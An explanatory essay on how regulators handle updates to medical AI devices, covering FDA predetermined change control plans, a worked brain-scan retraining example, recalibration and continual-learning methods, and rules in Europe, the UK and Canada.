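The FDA had already authorised several AI devices, typically with locked algorithms, when *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D* appeared. Gottlieb gave two examples from the previous year, one that detected diabetic retinopathy and one that alerted doctors to possible strokes. He said makers updated locked algorithms at intervals and checked each new version manually. According to the discussion paper, many changes were likely to involve retraining and need FDA review under the 2017 guidance.

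The FDA was looking for an alternative to this arrangement. It wrote that traditional device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies" and proposed letting makers agree some changes with it in advance. This is the idea behind predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

### What locking costs

A fault in a locked model may continue to affect patients until the regulator clears a new version. A maker can quickly repair a program that fails to meet its specification, but this exception doesn't cover a model that was already poor at recognising disease in some group of patients when it was cleared. In the heart-rhythm example, hospitals would miss three more patients in every 1,000 while they waited for the better version. Wu and colleagues found that makers who updated their AI devices typically did so 17 months after the previous authorisation. A locked model can also lose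 accuracy as the hospital around it changes, which is why Ferrario and Hatherley argue against stopping all updates.

Some makers may decide that an improvement is not worth another submission. Wu and colleagues examined FDA documents for 416 AI devices, covering authorisations up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of the devices at least once, but reported retraining only six on new data. The true number may be higher, because the documents for 22 devices list a change to the model without exact details. Makers had added functions far more often. For example, 55 devices had gained a prediction task, such as detecting fractures in more parts of the body.

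Wu and colleagues list regulatory hurdles among the likely reasons for so little retraining, along with the cost of data collection, expert labelling and computing. But regulatory review cannot be the whole explanation, because makers went through the same process to add functions. The researchers suggest that makers have a stronger financial incentive to advertise new features than to improve the original model.

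A defender of locking could therefore reply that health systems should keep the review and give makers better reasons to retrain, for example by paying more for an improved model. The review might also need to give hospitals more information. In the documents for the six retrained devices, only three makers stated how much data they had used.

Defenders of fixed models reply that people can work around a persistent fault if they know about it. The maker can warn hospitals, advise against using the program for certain patients, or withdraw it until a new version is ready. The maker can't do this for a fault that last night's update introduced and no one has noticed. This is a good argument for fixing software that reads chest X-rays, because a radiologist can read the films if the hospital switches it off. It is weaker for an eye-screening program in a clinic whose patients would otherwise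 go unexamined. Warnings also have to reach busy staff, who may have no more time to read them than to read about an update.

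## The case for updates agreed with the regulator in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a compromise between a locked model and one that changes freely. Before a device goes on sale, its maker lists the changes it expects to make later and the tests each must pass. The regulator reviews this plan along with the device. If an update fits the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application.

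The model usually stays locked between updates, so hospitals still use a version the maker has tested, but they can get updates without waiting for another review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay improvements that would help patients. The concern is reasonable because US makers rarely report retraining their models, though review is only one likely cause.

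The drawback of this speed is that the regulator does not see the results of each update before release. It judges only the method for making and testing updates.

### From the 2019 proposal to the 2025 guidance

The FDA proposed such plans in its 2019 discussion paper and began to authorise them before any law mentioned them. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, a program that guides users as they take ultrasound images of the heart. In its action plan of January 2021, the FDA highlighted the maker's use of a PCCP for future modifications.

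Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The law lets a manufacturer make a significant change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may also require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

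The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) considers the new title the most noteworthy revision because it covers AI in general, not only machine learning. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, notes a new section on how makers should number and maintain successive versions of a plan. Unlike the 2022 law, the guidance is not binding.

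The FDA issued a further version on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It seems to differ little from the December 2024 text. The FDA's web page for *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists no changes, and describes the same three-part plan and three routes to authorisation: 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August version's advice on labels and quality systems, its flowchart and its example scenarios, all of which were already in the December version.

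The FDA has also drafted guidance on plans for all medical devices, with or without AI. HLC's *AI as health care* lists finishing that guidance among the agency's priorities for 2026.

### What a plan contains

The December 2024 guidance, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces in full, divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

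In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will put each update into use, and whether every hospital will get the same update. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific. "Improve accuracy" would be too vague, because nobody could say in advance which test would show that the maker had succeeded.

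The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change, and has four components:

- Data management covers where new cases will come from, how experts will decide the correct answer for each, and how the maker will keep test cases away from the people developing the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what will prompt the work, such as a certain number of new cases or signs of performance drift.
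- Performance evaluation covers the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, meaning the results an update must achieve before release. The maker must compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one, which guards against small losses that add up.
- Update procedures cover how the maker will install the new version, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

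In the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change by itself, how one change might affect another, and their combined effect. For example, retraining a model and adding a new camera might each be safe alone, but the retrained model might perform poorly on the new camera's pictures. The maker must also explain how the tests in the protocol would control each risk.

### Which changes qualify

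The FDA describes three types of change that may suit a plan. A maker may retrain a model on new data of the same type to improve its accuracy. It may extend the device to new sources of input, such as another model of scanner, or make limited additions to the input, such as the patient's age. It may also adapt the device to a particular group within the authorised patient population, if the maker previously lacked enough data on that group. All changes must keep the device within its intended use.

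The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical cases, including one about software that examines pictures of skin lesions for primary care staff. The software's maker can add support for two smartphones whose cameras meet the specification in its plan. The maker would need a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera, which the plan does not mention, or to offer the software directly to patients, who would face risks that the plan does not address.

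Another case involves an alarm that detects when intensive care patients are becoming unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. After one round of retraining, the maker discovers that the model can also predict instability before it starts. This might be more valuable than the planned improvement, but the maker cannot advertise it without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

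A maker can also break its plan by making a permitted change with a method other than the one the plan sets out. In a case about ventilator settings, the maker retrains the model for a group of patients named in the plan, as the plan allows, but has to use a different standard from the plan's for judging the correct answer. It therefore needs a new submission.

### Failed tests and notices to users

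If an update fails its acceptance criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the result and not release the update. The one exception is that the maker may run the test again if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is sensible if a hospital sent damaged files, but it also gives a maker that dislikes a result a reason to look for an outside cause.

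If the maker released the update anyway, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The maker also cannot simply loosen the criteria, because a change to the plan will generally need its own authorisation.

The FDA wants the device's label to say that it uses machine learning, that it has a PCCP, and that updates may alter its performance or how people should use it. After an update, the maker should describe what changed, how well the device now performs and what data it used. The label should not mention changes that are still only planned, since a doctor might assume they had already been made. The FDA also asks whether users can decline an update, and whether the maker could restore an earlier version if something went wrong.

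### Automatic and site-specific updates

A plan can in principle cover continual learning. The FDA says it will consider plans that let software put updates into use without a person's approval, but it notes that these are more complex and suggests that makers discuss them with the agency first. It also suggests limiting how far such updates can go. For instance, a maker might let a model adjust its alarm threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 and require a person's approval for any change outside that range.

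A plan may also allow different updates at different hospitals. The maker must say which local conditions would justify a separate version, and the label must describe each hospital's version. In the ventilator case, the maker installs the retrained model only at the hospitals where it applies. Copies of the same product could therefore come to differ, as they could under continual learning, but the regulator would have agreed in advance how and why.

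### A worked example: adding a new scanner

Suppose a program detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans, and the FDA has authorised it for two makes of scanner. A third make is becoming popular. Its images are slightly different, so the plan allows the program's developer to retrain the model on scans from the new machine.

The protocol requires 1,000 test scans from the new machine, 400 of them with bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists decide the correct answer for each scan, and the developers cannot see the test set. While writing the impact assessment, the maker realised that the streaks metal clips from earlier brain surgery cause on scans might look different on the new machine, so it set a separate limit for patients who have had such surgery. The maker also has to show that the retrained model still works on the old scanners.

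The maker retrains the model, runs the tests and gets these results:

| Test | Limit in the plan | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New scanner: bleeding detected** | Whole 95% confidence interval above 85% | 368 of 400 (92%; interval 89% to 94%) | Pass |
| **New scanner: healthy scans cleared** | Whole 95% confidence interval above 85% | 546 of 600 (91%; interval 88% to 93%) | Pass |
| **Old scanners: bleeding detected** | At most 3 percentage points worse than the original, allowing for chance | 463 of 500, against 460 for the original; at worst about 1 point lower | Pass |
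| **New scanner: bleeding detected after earlier brain surgery** | At least 43 of 50 | 38 of 50 (76%) | Fail |

The model missed nearly one in four cases of bleeding among patients who had had brain surgery. Its overall sensitivity was still 92% because it detected 330 of the 350 cases in other patients, or 94%.

With only 50 such patients, chance could explain part of the shortfall. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 63% to 86%, which just includes the 85% the maker used to set its limit. But the maker chose that limit before seeing the result, so it cannot now argue that 38 is close enough.

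The maker investigates and finds that the files are sound, but the training data included only 12 patients with metal clips who had been scanned on the new scanner. The failure is real, so the maker records it and does not release the update. Hospitals with the old scanners keep their current version, and those with the new scanner cannot yet use the program on its images.

The maker might want to release the update for everyone except patients who have had brain surgery, but it would need to ask the FDA because the plan does not provide for that restriction. Instead, it collects 200 more scans from such patients, retrains the model and tests it on a fresh set of scans, as the plan allows. This time the model detects bleeding in 47 of the 50 patients who have had surgery and passes the other tests. The maker releases the update, adds the new scanner and the results to the label, and writes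 to its customers.

The FDA has not examined either set of results. The maker keeps them in its own files, where an inspector could find them, and must summarise the change in any later application to the FDA for the same device. The agency does not intend to review again whether such a change was adequate.

### Fibresolve, a real update under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for updates agreed in advance. The original version used only the scan. The second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air they can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these are missing, the program uses the original model.

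*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The original detected the disease in 34 of them and the new version in 37, while false alarms fell from 29 to 26. The researchers acknowledge that these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Several of them work for the maker, IMVARIA.

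The plan required the new version to meet the original's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure, allowing for chance. It did not require an improvement. The new version passed easily. But 10 points is a generous margin for a program that detects about four cases in ten, and a version that detected two fewer patients than the original would probably have passed too.

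The company had tested the original on the same 300 patients. None of them were in the training data, and reusing them allows a direct comparison and is much cheaper than a new study. But if a company tests version after version on the same patients, it may end up choosing the one that happens to suit them. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. The scans also date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison cannot show how the new version performs on more recent patients.

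### How many devices have a plan

Few radiology AI devices have an update plan agreed with the FDA in advance. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found plans for 34 of the 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list. The number is growing, since 22 of the 34 received clearance in 2025. The review also reports that the FDA has refused a petition for a 510(k) exemption for programs that help detect disease, so their makers still have a reason to want a plan.

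Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans for 5.4% of the AI devices that the FDA authorised across all medical fields from 2023 to 2025 (43 of 794), as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher figure for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168).

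These counts conflict. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 already total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Poor records may be part of the explanation. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match its summary of the device, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. Even the highest figure means that five out of six newly authorised devices had no plan.

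Most of the changes in the radiology plans involve retraining on new data, making the device work with more equipment, or refining the algorithm. Outsiders can often learn little more than that. The reviewers scored the public documents on eight points from the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None of the public summaries explained how the maker would continuously monitor performance, or how large a drop would lead it to retrain the model. Makers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries, so the plans themselves may contain this information, but a hospital choosing a product cannot check whether they do.

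Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans in their sample publicly reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. Among plans with a notification method, only 30% relied on writing to users directly, while 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, which a busy radiologist could easily miss.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" and say that its causes have not been identified. One possible cause is that makers must spend time and money on a plan up front, for updates they may never make. If makers would rather add features than retrain the original model, as their past updates suggest, a plan is less useful to them, because new functions usually fall outside it.

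### Planned changes in Europe, the UK and Canada

The EU's AI Act also exempts planned and documented changes to a learning system. The maker must explain the technical measures that will keep the system within the law. But the Act requires nothing as specific as the FDA's protocol, so more depends on the notified body that assesses the device.

A notified body may still have to approve a significant change under European device law, even if the AI Act does not require a new assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to the device rules, which would bring them closer to the AI Act.

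Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, medical devices that need a notified body become subject to the high-risk rules on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

In 2022 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a project on AI that changes after release, as part of a wider reform of its software rules. It called this Project Ship of Theseus, after the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same once every plank has been replaced. In October 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five non-binding principles for PCCPs. A plan should be limited in scope, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users and maintained throughout the product's life. The principles build on broader advice about machine learning that the three agencies issued in 2021, which *From Bench to Bedside*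 describes.

Canada has gone further towards the American system. Under guidance that Health Canada published in February 2025, makers can include a PCCP when they apply for a device licence, and then make the planned changes without applying to amend the licence. Japan introduced a similar procedure in 2020. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national agencies coordinate their rules, adopted general principles for machine learning in January 2025. These cover monitoring and the risks of retraining, but leave each country to decide how to authorise planned changes. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes worldwide adoption of PCCPs as "burgeoning".

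### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan covers only the changes its maker foresaw. A company that wrote one for a chest X-ray program in 2019 would not have included a function for detecting COVID-19. A newly discovered fault may also need a fix the plan does not cover, and patients would then wait for a review just as they would without a plan.

Defenders of PCCPs can reply that an unforeseen change ought to go to the regulator, because nobody has agreed a test for it. The maker also needs to foresee only the type of remedy, not the cause of the problem. With a plan to retrain the model whenever sensitivity falls below 88%, it can respond to a new scanner, a new treatment or a change in the local population without having predicted any of them. It can also ask the FDA to amend the plan, and the agency says it will focus its review on the amendment if the device itself has hardly changed.

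This reply works well for a program with a narrow task, such as finding bleeding on a scan. It is less convincing for assistants built on foundation models. A maker can foresee that its supplier will release a new model, but not which of the assistant's many possible answers will change, so it may not know what to test. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on generative AI for mental health (Guerrieri, 2025), the FDA raised as open questions how specific a plan can be for this technology and what limits automatic updates would need.

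Unforeseen harms are a more serious problem than unforeseen changes. In the brain-scan example, the maker stopped a dangerous update because it had thought of metal clips beforehand. Otherwise, the update would have passed every test with a sensitivity of 92%, and the maker would have released a model that missed nearly a quarter of the bleeds in patients who had had brain surgery. An FDA reviewer assessing a new 510(k) would at least have had a chance to ask about those patients after seeing the results, whereas a reviewer assessing a plan has to think of them before any results exist.

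The FDA can reduce this risk by insisting on a long list of subgroups when it reviews the plan, but no list will be complete. The remaining safeguard is to monitor how the update performs on patients after release, which the public summaries describe less than any other part of the plans.

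## The case for models that keep learning in use

A locked model can repeat a mistake for months until a new version is released, and an update plan covers only the changes its maker foresaw. Some researchers conclude that frequent updating is a safety measure and that a model should keep learning from the data of new patients.

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues asked whether a regulator that has judged an AI product safe should allow only that version on the market or let the product keep learning. They called this the "update problem". It seldom arises for drugs, but much of the potential benefit of medical AI comes from its capacity to improve with new data.

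In response to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, Babic and colleagues argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the main risks. The patients may change, or the relationship between a symptom and a disease may, as when a new treatment makes an old warning sign less dangerous. A model may also be unstable and treat two similar patients very differently. A locked model can have all of these problems, so they wanted regulators to put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into plans for future changes.

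This supports monitoring models more strongly than it supports letting them change freely. In Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, the same researchers warn that subtle updates can cause "large and costly mistakes".

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, proposed that hospitals set up units in which clinicians, statisticians and IT staff look after each AI model. These would be similar to the hospital teams that already track infections or surgical complications and try to reduce them. Their example is a program that warns of a sudden fall in blood pressure. Its forecasts will always be slightly wrong, which is acceptable if the errors stay within the maker's stated margin. But the errors may grow if the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure. The unit would then find the cause and decide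 whether to repair the data feed, update the model or suspend it.

Such a unit could update a model only when a problem appears, or regularly even if nobody has found one. Regular updates could improve a model as well as maintain it, and could reduce the number of patients exposed to a faulty version. Feng and colleagues also warn that any update may make a model worse.

More recent papers make the case for particular fields. *Deep Learning for Semen Analysis in Male Infertility* (2026) points out that laboratories periodically recalibrate their microscopes, which subtly alters the images, so a frozen model slowly becomes "calibrated to a world that no longer exists". *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models* argues that foundation models for cancer should keep absorbing new treatments and screening practices. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes that regulators ask for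 continuing proof that a model's calibration and errors stay within set limits, and review models less often once they prove stable.

### From recalibration to online learning

The mildest kind of update, recalibration, leaves the model as it is and corrects the risks it produces. The usual formula, which *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces to Cox in 1958, is:

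logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the model's predicted risk and p′ is the corrected one. The logit of a risk is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The intercept a moves every prediction up or down, and the slope b spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. A statistician estimates both from recent patients whose outcomes are known. If the model is already well calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1.

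Suppose a model predicted a 20% risk of a complication for each of 1,000 recent patients, but only 110 had one. A 20% risk is odds of 0.25, or a logit of −1.39. Keeping the slope b at 1 and setting the intercept a to −0.7 lowers the logit to −2.09, which is odds of 0.124, or a risk of about 11%. The same correction lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 33%.

If the model's predictions are too extreme, b should be below 1. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, a risk of 80% becomes 67% and a risk of 20% becomes 33%.

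As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot make a model better at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. It can still change who receives treatment. If an alarm goes off at 15%, patients whose predicted risk is recalibrated from 20% to 11% will no longer trigger it. This is right if doctors chose 15% because treatment is worthwhile only above that risk. If they chose it to produce a manageable number of alarms, they need to lower the threshold to about 8% to keep the same alarms.

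*Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* shows that recalibrating a model without also changing its threshold can cause it to flag every patient. A model built on British data greatly underestimated how many of 135 patients at a Chinese hospital had marked depressive symptoms. Changing the intercept made the predicted risks much more accurate, but it also put all the patients above the old threshold of 11.7%, including the 46 without such symptoms. Before the change, half of those 46 had been below it.

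Revision, a stronger update, changes some of the model's coefficients (the weights it gives to inputs such as age) or only the last layer of a neural network. Full retraining can change all the parameters, and developers may add new inputs at the same time. These stronger updates can correct how a model ranks patients, but they need more data and can fit the model to chance patterns in that data.

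*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compared several updates of a model for early pregnancies that doctors cannot locate on ultrasound. The model estimates whether the pregnancy is normal, failing or outside the womb. The table gives the model's Brier score on later patients. This score measures the squared gap between predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better.

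| Update | What changes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nothing | 0.172 |
| **Intercept only** | The overall level of the risks | 0.165 |
| **Recalibration** | The level and spread of the risks | 0.158 |
| **Refitting** | The model's coefficients | 0.157 |
| **Refitting with new curves** | The coefficients and the shape of the inputs' effects | 0.153 |
| **Extension** | The model gains a new input, the hormone progesterone | 0.150 |

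Recalibration, the simplest update, achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement that the strongest update did. A formal statistical test still favoured refitting over recalibration here, but recalibration was a good option for a hospital with little data.

Online learning updates a model after every patient or small batch of patients. It can use any of these methods, so a model that recalibrates itself every day may change less in a year than one that its maker fully retrains once.

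*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a survival calculator for patients in hospital with COVID-19. After every 500 new patients, the calculator checked its calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated itself if the average error was more than three percentage points. Correcting the intercept alone worked almost as well as full recalibration.

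Even recalibration can make a model's predictions worse. *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* tested original and recalibrated versions of a program that predicts delirium in hospital. Among Swiss patients, the original versions were well calibrated, but the recalibrated ones consistently underestimated the risk.

### Copies that differ between hospitals

Hatherley and Sparrow's objection, that regulators would have to monitor every hospital's copy of a learning model, still needs an answer.

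Feng and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that hospitals and makers will probably share the work. Each hospital would make small adjustments for its own patients, and the maker would release larger updates based on data from many hospitals. The maker would be judging its own product if it did everything, and a hospital working alone could not learn from patients elsewhere. They also want an independent body to run the monitoring, and a regulator that can suspend a product's licence if the product's performance deteriorates at several sites.

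This is a good answer when the local adjustment is recalibration. A hundred hospitals would then share the same underlying model, each with its own a and b. A regulator could list all the pairs on one page and check the hospitals with unusual ones for problems. The answer is poor if each hospital retrains a neural network, because nobody can tell from millions of changed parameters what the model will now do. Many small hospitals would also struggle to find the staff and data systems for either kind of update.

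### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Wu and colleagues' chest X-ray model got worse at the NIH after retraining on Boston's X-rays. This fits the pattern of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills because training on new cases changes the parameters those skills depended on, and nothing in the new cases reveals the loss.

One remedy for forgetting, replay, mixes stored old cases into the new training data. *Stable-Drift* (2025) describes a way to choose those cases. After a trial round of training on a new hospital's scans, the method finds the earlier patients whose scans the model now represents most differently and stores those patients' scans. In a test on COVID-19 CT scans from several hospitals, this reduced forgetting more than choosing old cases at random.

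Developers can also limit how far important parameters move. A method called elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the model's training error:

penalty = (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

In this formula, θᵢ* is a parameter's old value, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. The developer chooses λ. A high λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

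In *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies on intensive care records. They trained models on patients from a large Boston hospital, retrained them on patients from one of four US regions, and then averaged the AUC for Boston and the new region. On the task of recognising 25 conditions, with the South as the new region, plain retraining scored 0.66. Limiting parameter changes did not help, standard replay raised the score to 0.73, and combining the two reached 0.74.

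The remedies mattered less for other tasks. After a model moved to the South, plain retraining already scored 0.85 at predicting deaths in hospital, and the combination added less than 0.02. For predicting death within the next 24 hours after a move to the Northeast, the combination did slightly worse than plain retraining. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a remedy will help without testing it on its own task. All the methods King and colleagues tested also need some patient records from the old hospital, and privacy rules may forbid sharing them.

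Another safeguard is to run the old and new versions side by side. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the FDA's device centre, explains how to interpret the results. Suppose a model scored 0.6 on last year's patients, and its updated version scores 0.8 on this year's. If the old version also scores 0.8 on this year's patients, the higher score is due to easier cases, and the update has achieved nothing. The paper defines "learning" as the difference between the two versions' scores on the same new cases, and "retention" as the new version's performance on earlier test sets, with more weight given to recent sets.

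In one simulation, researchers froze all but the last layer of an X-ray model while the patient population gradually changed. The model still performed well on earlier patients but did worse on current ones. A developer who limits updates too strictly to preserve earlier performance may end up with many of the problems of a locked model.

If an update does harm, the hospital can roll back to the previous version, provided the maker has kept it and someone has noticed the harm. Rolling back is less useful if the hospital updated because the previous version had become inaccurate.

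### Tests on past hospital records

In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) tried to design updates with a mathematical safety guarantee. Their method starts from the assumption that the original model is right and moves away from it as evidence accumulates, so a few unusual patients have little effect. A second version also allows for the best correction to change over time.

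They measured safety by what they called Type I regret:

Type I regret = average error with updating − average error with the model locked

Type I regret is the amount by which an updating method's error exceeds that of the locked model, or zero if the difference is negative. Error here is a penalty that grows as a predicted probability gets further from what happened. A method that updates too eagerly will have a high Type I regret. Locking the model keeps Type I regret at zero but can produce a high Type II regret, which is the gap between a method's error and that of the best possible updates chosen with hindsight.

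For the simpler method, the guaranteed limit on Type I regret is proportional to (d / T) × log(1 + T / d), where d is the number of parameters the method updates and T is the number of patients it has processed. For recalibration, which updates two parameters, the limit is over 40 times lower after 10,000 patients than after 100. The limit rises with the number of parameters, so it would be too high to be useful for a neural network that relearns millions of them.

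The researchers tested the methods on 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco health system between 2012 and 2020. The model had to predict which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The researchers trained it on the first 2,500 admissions, set its initial calibration with the next 1,000, and then went through the rest in order, ten at a time. For each group of ten, the model made its predictions before the researchers revealed the diagnoses and updated the correction.

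COPD diagnoses became less common over those years, so the locked model came to overestimate risk. Its calibration error averaged 1.53 on an index where zero is perfect. The simpler method reduced this to 0.69 and the more flexible one to 0.45. The AUC hardly changed from 0.90, as expected with recalibration.

Feng and colleagues also retrained the underlying model after every 270 admissions and used their methods to weight the old and new versions. This raised the AUC to about 0.92. The retrained model alone had an equally high AUC, but its calibration error was 0.66, compared with 0.43 and 0.48 for the two mixtures. Keeping the original model in the mixture therefore improved calibration and also provided a fallback.

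The guarantee applies only to the average over the whole period. In a simulation, the researchers made the retrained model suddenly deteriorate. Their methods also got worse, then recovered as they gave that model less weight. The average could still be good, but that would not help a patient seen before the methods recovered.

Small groups of patients can also benefit less. In another simulation, where one group made up 20% of the patients, the flexible method with a single correction for everyone left a calibration error of 0.59 in that group and 0.18 in the majority. Both errors were far lower than with the locked model, but each group would have its own guarantee only if it were corrected separately.

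A more recent experiment, reported in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers trained a neural network on records from 2010 to 2018 to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. When the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data, the system retrained the model on recent patients. Retraining worked best with about 60 days of records.

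These updates worked better than updates at fixed intervals, and better than the locked model during the pandemic. Longer training caused forgetting. The published gain in AUC over the locked model, 0.44, is hard to believe. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing, yet the same paper reports scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model across disease groups. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months they used to judge the result. The experiment is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but it is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

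Both studies replayed old records, so the models never influenced anyone's care. In live use, a model that keeps learning can create a feedback loop. For example, its warning may lead doctors to prevent the event it predicted, and the model may then learn from the outcome as if the patient had never been at risk.

### What a trial of a changing model tests

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) raises the objection that once a system learns something new, the version treating patients is no longer the one the regulator validated. A year-long trial of a model that updates every week tests about 50 versions, and the hospital will then use another.

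Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that a trial should test the whole system, including its users and its method of updating. Researchers would compare outcomes, such as hospital readmissions, between patients treated with the changing system and a control group. They would not need to attribute the result to any one version. The proposal mainly concerns large language models.

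Rosenthal and colleagues point to a precedent in early drug trials. For over 30 years, some of these trials have used a statistical model that learns from each patient's response and adjusts which treatment the next patient receives. Regulators already accept evidence from such trials. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the statistical model selects from treatments that researchers defined beforehand, while a retrained AI model may make a new kind of mistake.

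A trial of the whole system can show that a method of updating has worked well so far, which is useful if later updates resemble the earlier ones. Updates that differ have to be caught another way. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends monitoring after the trial to decide when a new formal evaluation is due. Updates during the trial need checks too, because unvalidated updates may put participants at risk, according to *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

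Even supporters of continual learning accept that it does not suit every product. Rosenthal and colleagues expect it to bring less benefit to image-based diagnosis than to loosely structured work such as writing notes. They also say the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act with no person involved. This would count against, and might rule out, continual learning in IDx-DR and in software that reports chest X-rays on its own.

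### No authorised device appears to learn continually

The FDA had authorised no AI device with an unlocked model by November 2024, and there is no sign that it has since. Burgon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that AI devices in clinical use "traditionally" have locked models. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, reports that most clinical models still learn from one fixed dataset and then stay the same.

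*Deep Learning for Semen Analysis in Male Infertility* questions whether PCCPs suit a model that changes with every new sample, because nobody can validate such a model in the traditional way. A maker could instead ask the regulator to validate the updating method, and could offer results like Feng and colleagues' regret limits as evidence. So far, such limits exist only for simple corrections with few parameters.

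Some researchers prefer to let models learn within limits. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* recommends updating the whole system periodically, after a full evaluation, even if the model learns continuously. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* suggests letting a device learn in a low-risk setting and then freezing it until the next planned version. People can also check the cases a model learns from. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes NeoMedSys, a platform on which radiologists label new scans and correct the program's outlines before the cases are used for near-real-time retraining. The guide discourages retraining without such supervision.

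## The case for testing and supervising AI as doctors are

A program that detects bleeding on brain scans does one task, so its maker can test it on a representative set of scans. An assistant that talks with patients must handle a much wider range of inputs, because patients can tell it anything. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a million combinations, and two patients with the same facts will describe them differently. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's view that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

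Medical schools also cannot test students on every patient they will meet, so new doctors pass examinations on a sample of cases, work under supervision and gain independence gradually. Some health policy researchers want AI to go through the same stages.

### Licences for clinical AI

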